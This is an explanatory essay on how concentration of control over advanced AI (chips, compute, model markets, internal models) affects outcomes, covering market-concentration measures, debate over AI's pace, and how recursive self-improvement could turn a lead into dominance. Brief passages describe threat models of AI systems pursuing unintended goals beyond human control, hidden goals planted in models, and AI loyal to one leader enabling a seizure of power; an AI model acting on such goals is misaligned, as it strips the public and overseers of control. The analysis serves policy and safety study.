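# How concentration of control over advanced AI shapes whether its outcomes are beneficial or catastrophic

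## Who controls advanced AI, and what could go well or badly

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI systems. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China. The main American ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek. Their systems answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole assignments with little supervision. Building one takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them, and tens of billions of dollars a year. Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people, companies or states make the decisions about building, using and withholding these systems.

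A company can have a large market share without yet having power over other people. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. No AI company is near that point. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no company of any kind earns even 1 percent of world GDP. The concern is where present trends could lead if AI comes to do much of the work that economies, governments and armies depend on.

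### Three questions in one word

"Concentration" covers three separate questions: how many frontier developers exist, who makes the decisions inside each one (a board, a founder with special voting shares, or a handful of executives), and how far a state directs them through ownership, contracts, export rules or threats.

The number of organizations developing advanced AI doesn't determine how many people control it. Ten rival developers could each obey a single person, while one national project could answer to a parliament. Ten people would make all the decisions in the first case, yet someone who counted only companies would think it much safer than the second.

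Who leads the companies developing advanced AI has been partly a matter of chance. In an interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Company leaders have so far needed the cooperation of their boards and senior staff, but Stead and Hobbs argue that AI systems loyal to a company's leader could make that cooperation unnecessary.

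States can direct developers they do not own. US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy, and the US Department of War has fought Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. A remedy for one kind of concentration can also worsen another. For example, 80,000 Hours says stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

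### Who holds what in late 2026

Chips are the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. According to Stead and Hobbs, the American designer Nvidia took 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which means making chips to other companies' designs, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that Samsung had 5.9 percent, China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, and no other company reached 4 percent.

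Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly on chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google also took 67 percent of spending on cloud computing of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

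AI developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, which makes Google both a supplier to Anthropic and its competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates of the chips each developer was using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are highly uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have been ahead of OpenAI. Together the five used about 6 million, roughly 30 percent of the world's stock, assuming Google's 5 million is a quarter of that stock. Epoch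 AI thinks their share could rise considerably within a few years.

Estimates of concentration among AI model suppliers conflict. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many competing models, the largest supplier has only 19 percent of use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the prices companies charge for running language models, puts OpenAI's share of that market at 34 percent, down from 65 percent three years earlier. In a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, large companies sent about 56 percent of their model spending to OpenAI, The Decoder reported.

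Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that *Artificial Intelligence* counts for 2025, and American ones released 68. China can lead this count with only 5 percent of computing power because a modest model counts as much as the best one in the world.

The capital required to develop advanced AI keeps the number of competitors small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the big data-centre owners would spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Two companies earn the large majority of AI startup revenue, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

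The last layer is access to models that only their developers can use. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already run some models internally without releasing them, and that access to the best ones could narrow further if they become more dangerous or if competition weakens. Because these models aren't sold, there are no market shares to report, and outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to disclose.

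### Two ways to measure concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent of sales accounts for more than half of the total. A monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, in this case 3.3.

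*Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines defines a market as "highly concentrated" above 1,800, so the example is well over the line. Five equal firms give 2,000 and six give 1,667. The second Trump administration kept the guidelines, The Global Legal Post reports. The agencies use the threshold to flag mergers, and it was not derived from the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a deal adds more than 100 points in a market above 1,800, they presume that it harms competition.

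The same arithmetic gives very different results at different layers.

| What is counted | Index | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | about 5,350 | sum from the five shares in The Tribune |
| Computing power used by five frontier developers, end of 2025 | about 2,220 | sum from Epoch AI's medians |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Market for running language models, first quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
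| Model use on OpenRouter | about 1,150 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | about 5,539 | *Artificial Intelligence* |

A concentration index of 2,220 for five developers means their shares are fairly even, since five firms cannot score below 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls its score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which fits the looser thresholds of 2010. Under the current thresholds the market is still highly concentrated, even though the index has fallen from 4,558 in early 2023. How concentrated the model layer looks also depends on which market is measured. OpenAI's 56 percent share of large companies' spending would alone contribute 3,136 points, whereas routing platforms attract customers who like to switch between models.

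Measured concentration also depends on how participants are weighted. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to the number of business relationships each organisation has, and finds that the 1,204 organisations in its network of model suppliers are as concentrated as a network of fewer than 36 equal players. The data search started from 36 model providers, so the result partly reflects the starting list. The paper adds that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

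The other measure is the leader's advantage in months, which is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score on some scale of capability. By this measure, Epoch AI put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

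A market can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose two companies with equally good systems each have half of all sales. The index is 5,000, but neither company has a lead. If six companies have equal sales, the index is only 1,667, but one of them could be privately running a system a year ahead of its rivals' systems. Neither sales figures nor a comparison of released models would reveal that lead. The index is the better guide to customers' bargaining power, while the lead is the better guide to whether one developer could outmanoeuvre everyone else. How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving and whether leads tend to grow.

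### What could go well or badly

Six outcomes are at stake.

- Broad benefit: AI produces enough wealth, medicine and knowledge to leave most people much better off. 80,000 Hours thinks that living standards far above those of today's richest people are possible.
- Accident or loss of control: systems fail on a large scale, or pursue ends that their developers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop or reverse.
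- Misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist group that uses a model to help make a biological weapon.
- Seizure of power: a person or small group uses AI to take over a company, an army or a country outside the law.
- Slow loss of public influence. Nobody stages a coup, but governments and employers need people's work, taxes and cooperation less and less, and so have less reason to listen to them.
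- Unequal shares of gain and risk, where the owners of AI collect most of the income while people who had no say in its development bear much of the danger.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead sort the dangers by cause, into misuse by people, misalignment (systems with the wrong goals) and systemic effects that no single actor intended. They place the concentration of power among the systemic effects. That category fits the slow loss of influence but not a coup, which somebody intends, and the two call for different defences. Grey and Segerie also separate catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. By that definition, a stable dictatorship that nobody can remove is existential even if it kills no one.

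As fewer actors control advanced AI, some of these outcomes become more likely and others less likely. 80,000 Hours considers this concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but also presents arguments in its favor. A developer without competitors would have no commercial reason to skimp on safety. If a single actor held the dangerous capabilities, far fewer people could misuse them, and if one country held all the power, war between great powers would no longer be a threat. But whoever held that power would face few checks, and small groups with unchecked power have committed many of the worst atrocities in history.

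A contest for sole control also makes losing worse, and could push the contestants to take the same risks that a monopoly was supposed to remove. Some measures avoid the trade-off between preventing a monopoly and reducing other risks. For example, an audit for hidden goals in a model can catch both those planted by a scheming executive and those that arose by accident in training. 80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentration would, on balance, make the other dangers of AI better or worse.

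The heads of the leading companies describe much the same problem. Angelo reported that in February 2026 Amodei called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that AI could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could gain enormous power through it. He called the way between them a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In a podcast interview described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman also said that the world is better off with several competing AI efforts than with a single dominant one. Both men run companies that would suffer if a rival pulled far ahead, so they give up little by preferring a divided field. That preference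 would be better tested if one of their own companies were pulling ahead and its leader had to decide what to give up.

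## Whether AI's effects so far are mixed and gradual

How much power a lead in AI confers depends on how quickly better systems change the world outside the laboratory. The best-known case for a slow pace is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but took decades to do it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that working habits, company structures and laws limit how fast it can spread. They contrast this with the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, a system so capable that it remakes society whether or not anyone is ready.

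### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages that are often lumped together as "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People begin to use the products, and eventually organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Most of the economic effect arrives during this adaptation. A sudden advance in methods therefore need not cause a sudden change in society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give each stage its own measure and list what slows it.

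| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of people working with and without the tool | Systems can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
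| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The main precedent for gradual effects is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI products have also developed at different speeds. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they took over two decades because they practiced on real roads, where companies could not safely speed up the process.

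Researchers disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. More than 50 percent of the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such counts don't measure how much each person uses AI, or for what. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

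According to Narayanan's slides, when 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The ratio of these ranges implies an assumption that AI makes each hour of use about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, even a tool that everybody has tried does little for the economy until people use it for much more of the day. The estimates are old for this field and predate systems that can carry out long assignments alone.

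### What the 2026 revision changed

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the central claim but change much of the argument around it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions, and that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The tone of the newer essay is more urgent: they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call for "dramatic institutional change", and make measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement the first item on a research agenda.

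The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to turning its capabilities into real effects. Kapoor and his co-authors think many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

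Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make testing faster. This approach makes sense for getting the benefits of AI, but the possibility of speeding things up makes the slow pace less reassuring. If people can deliberately shorten such delays, gradual change is partly a policy choice, and a government that fears falling behind a rival might remove safeguards that were protecting people.

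### The case for sudden change

The strongest evidence for discontinuity is in what AI systems can do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people can check the counterexample extremely quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by brute force.

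In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) explains that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month.

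The normal-technology argument is consistent with all of this, because it concerns the speed of effects and allows for breakthroughs in methods. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not count against their view, nor a disappointing product in its favour. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and others can check it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks of this kind and open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

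Results on the Remote Labor Index are harder to reconcile with the view that AI's effects so far are mixed and gradual. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

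Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into benchmarks. They noted that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. That objection is much weaker against the index, which is built from paid work, but the index still leaves out most of what happens after a capability appears. A company could hand a freelance project to an AI without reorganising much else, because the project is self-contained and the client has already decided what to ask for. Work that depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and legal responsibility is harder to hand over. Somebody also has to check which projects the agent got wrong when it fails on 59 percent of them. That obstacle is shrinking quickly, since the success rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months.

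Some specific forecasts in the 2025 essay were riskier than its general thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which AI raised more donations than professional canvassers already count against the persuasion prediction.

### What trials, surveys and GDP figures have found

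In medicine, the strongest evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared radiologists using AI with the usual practice of two radiologists reading each scan. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference that size could have been due to chance. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had already shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload.

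This is a clear benefit, and it arrived as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Researchers had to wait until the interval between screenings had passed to count the cancers that screening had missed. Radiologists also remained part of the process. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. Narayanan's slides instead show projections of the profession growing for decades.

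Education has produced much less consistent results. Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors in different settings:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Stronger students gained most.
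- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those from the lessons without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
- At a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

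If scores follow a bell curve, the Sierra Leone result would raise an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the American university result would lower one to about the 36th. The trials differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the software and the outcomes measured, so they can't be averaged into one effect of "AI tutoring". Google also makes the tutor that did best. Still, the Tennessee result illustrates the gap between access and adoption, and a teacher led the lessons in Sierra Leone. How a school uses the software seems to matter at least as much as how capable the software is.

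Scientists have taken up AI much faster than one would expect from the early figures on work hours. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, more than a sixth of a 40-hour week. These are the scientists' own estimates, with no comparison group, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

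In the same survey, about 41 percent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said that it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to come up with ideas without making experiments equally easy to run, so more ideas were waiting to be tested.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with the construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

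Some estimates are much larger, mostly because they include imports. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.4 points after subtracting imported equipment, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reported that Furman thinks about 75 percent of data-centre investment goes on imports, which would also reduce Tedeschi's 1.7 points to about 0.4. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School argues in IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". A domestic contribution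 of 0.4 points is too small to support that claim unless the indirect effects are much larger than Furman believes.

These GDP figures mainly reflect spending on building AI and the wealth of people who own shares in it. A country could have an enormous data-centre boom before its hospitals or law firms had changed at all. It could also gain large benefits that would mostly not be counted in GDP, such as earlier detection of tumours.

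### Why average effects say little about catastrophe

The measured effects of AI so far are uneven and mostly modest. This is good evidence about the typical use of AI in 2026 but weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would be a 97 percent chance of three years passing without one. At 10 percent a year, which almost anyone would consider intolerable, the chance would still be 73 percent. A few years without a catastrophe therefore hardly distinguish a safe technology from a very dangerous one, and a randomised trial of an ordinary use, such as mammograms, does not help to tell them apart.

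In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) expects AI's typical effects to be predictable and manageable, like those of earlier technologies, but thinks its worst outcomes could resemble those of nuclear weapons. One of his tests for telling a gradual transition from a rupture is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The evidence above suggests they are still adapting. But another test is whether harm grows faster than oversight, and that could happen abruptly even after society has adapted well for a long time.

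Slow adoption protects people from some dangers much better than others. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but is more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same capability. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They call the US government's record on this underwhelming.

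Frontier developers can also skip much of the delay that sales, regulation and customers' caution impose on everybody else, because they already use their own unreleased models internally. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that an organisation will test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that secrecy and other special conditions call for a separate analysis. That is a large omission for anyone worried about one government or faction gaining overwhelming force.

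In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might fail, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to respond. Critics can accept this and still ask which outside limits would restrain a system that mainly needs computers, or a person who wants to use AI to break into computers.

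More data on current effects may not bring the two sides together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. The guests disagreed about what would happen next and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. One podcast's guests are an unusual sample, but the pattern fits the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology, where both sides can read the same adoption survey and become more confident in their own views.

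Governments have to act before the debate is settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What the pace means for whoever is ahead

A four-month lead is about 3 percent of a ten-year transition and two-thirds of a six-month one. In the slow case, rivals can copy the leader's methods and customers can change supplier. Courts have time to hear a case and its appeals, and voters get at least one election in which to object. In the fast case, the leader might finish using its advantage before any of those checks began to work.

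Furman expects most of the economy to look like the slow case. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares improvements in the best models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and almost nobody else. He expects most businesses to manage with models well short of the best. He also sees little of the lock-in that made Google and Facebook dominant, because people don't need to use the same chatbot as their friends. In Krugman's *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026), a conversation between three economists, Furman notes that Claude will even help customers switch to ChatGPT if they find Claude too expensive.

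Furman makes an exception for national security. He thinks that in cybersecurity and military espionage, having the very best system is really important and the second best may not work. RAND, a policy research organisation, likewise separates the race to develop advanced AI from the race to adopt it throughout the economy, and lists military power as another separate race. A country could adopt AI widely and well and still be vulnerable to a rival with a better system for breaking into its networks. So slow adoption by ordinary companies offers the least protection in the areas where a lead is worth most.

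Gradual change can also concentrate power, because it gives an industry leader time to buy competitors, hire lobbyists and make itself hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor count the concentration of power among the risks that matter more if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because people and companies will use it to advance their own interests. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few approved developers. Such limits might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also strengthen the developers allowed to keep building. They advise governments to encourage competition cautiously and be ready to change course.

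That advice depends on noticing in time that the pace has changed. Surveys of users, school trials and GDP statistics would probably show a change late, because they track the slowest parts of AI's spread. The earliest signs would more likely appear inside the frontier developers, where a new model can start helping to build its successor before anyone outside has used it.

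## How a small lead could become lasting dominance

Imitators often catch up with a pioneer because they can skip its failed experiments. Recursive self-improvement could work against them, because if a developer's best model speeds up work on the next one, the developer in the lead will also progress faster.

### How an advantage feeds itself

The leading developer uses its model to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train models. The next model arrives sooner and does more of the work on its successor. Competitors could begin the same process months later, but 80,000 Hours thinks they might never catch up if they started far enough behind or if the leader's first jump in capability was big enough.

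Better models also earn money, which buys chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Revenue growth doesn't always favor the company that is ahead. Todd put OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, growing at Anthropic's rate, would catch up with OpenAI in about two years.

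User feedback is another asset. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on it. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, so its publisher usually doesn't see how they use it.

A developer can also keep its best systems for its own researchers. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A rival buying that much would pay about $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, and could buy only the models OpenAI chose to sell. But a developer that keeps a model secret gives up revenue that could buy more chips, while selling the model gives rivals something to copy.

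### When growth speeds itself up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI "researchers" could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. The 25-fold figure combines two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

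More researchers do not guarantee faster and faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β is higher if new ideas quickly become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies with A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if β is larger, the growth rate falls over time. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time while they designed its successor, but this did not lead to ever-faster progress in photocopiers.

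MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which means each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by about two-thirds. Sustained acceleration looks more plausible in software. They cite estimates that doubling software research effort generally more than doubles performance or efficiency, and they give roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating.

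### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.41 times as capable as the follower. If growth instead accelerates so that the leader's capability after t months is 1/(24 − t), the follower's is 1/(30 − t). The table scales both so that the leader starts at 1.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
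|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 3.43 | 7 |

The follower is always six months behind, so at month 23 it has reached the level the leader had at month 17. The ratio between their levels grows because the leader gains much more in its latest six months than in any earlier six.

The example assumes that one number can describe capability, that neither developer learns from the other, and that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, the last assumption means λ − β = 1, which would require that researchers duplicate almost none of each other's work and that ideas become barely harder to find. If λ − β were 0.2, each doubling would take only 13 percent less time than the last.

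The leader's capability also becomes infinite at month 24, which is impossible. If it hit a ceiling at month 23 instead, the follower would hit the same ceiling at month 29 and the ratio would return to 1. Such a lead becomes lasting dominance only if the ceiling is very far off or the leader uses its advantage before the follower catches up, such as by buying up the chips its rival needs.

### How far the loop has gone

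OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of assignments to write code to run finished models.

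iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its newest models, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

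Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division of labour. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, calculates that research output per person has still more than doubled if the quality of the code has held up, though some of his colleagues disagree.

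Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person could make the code four times faster in four to eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic also tested judgement by having models suggest the next step at moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, but only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had already made a strong choice.

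*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the AI agents whose papers expert reviewers rejected had proposed some impressive research directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data. The agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Work that AI can't yet speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 percent of a project ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

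The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

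Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People tend to overestimate such gains, but limits on computing power and human judgement could also explain the gap between 12 and 2.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The writer Ramez Naam agrees that AI helps improve itself but doubts that this feedback loop can run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. METR's finding that the pace doubled does not refute him, since the loop could still level off later.

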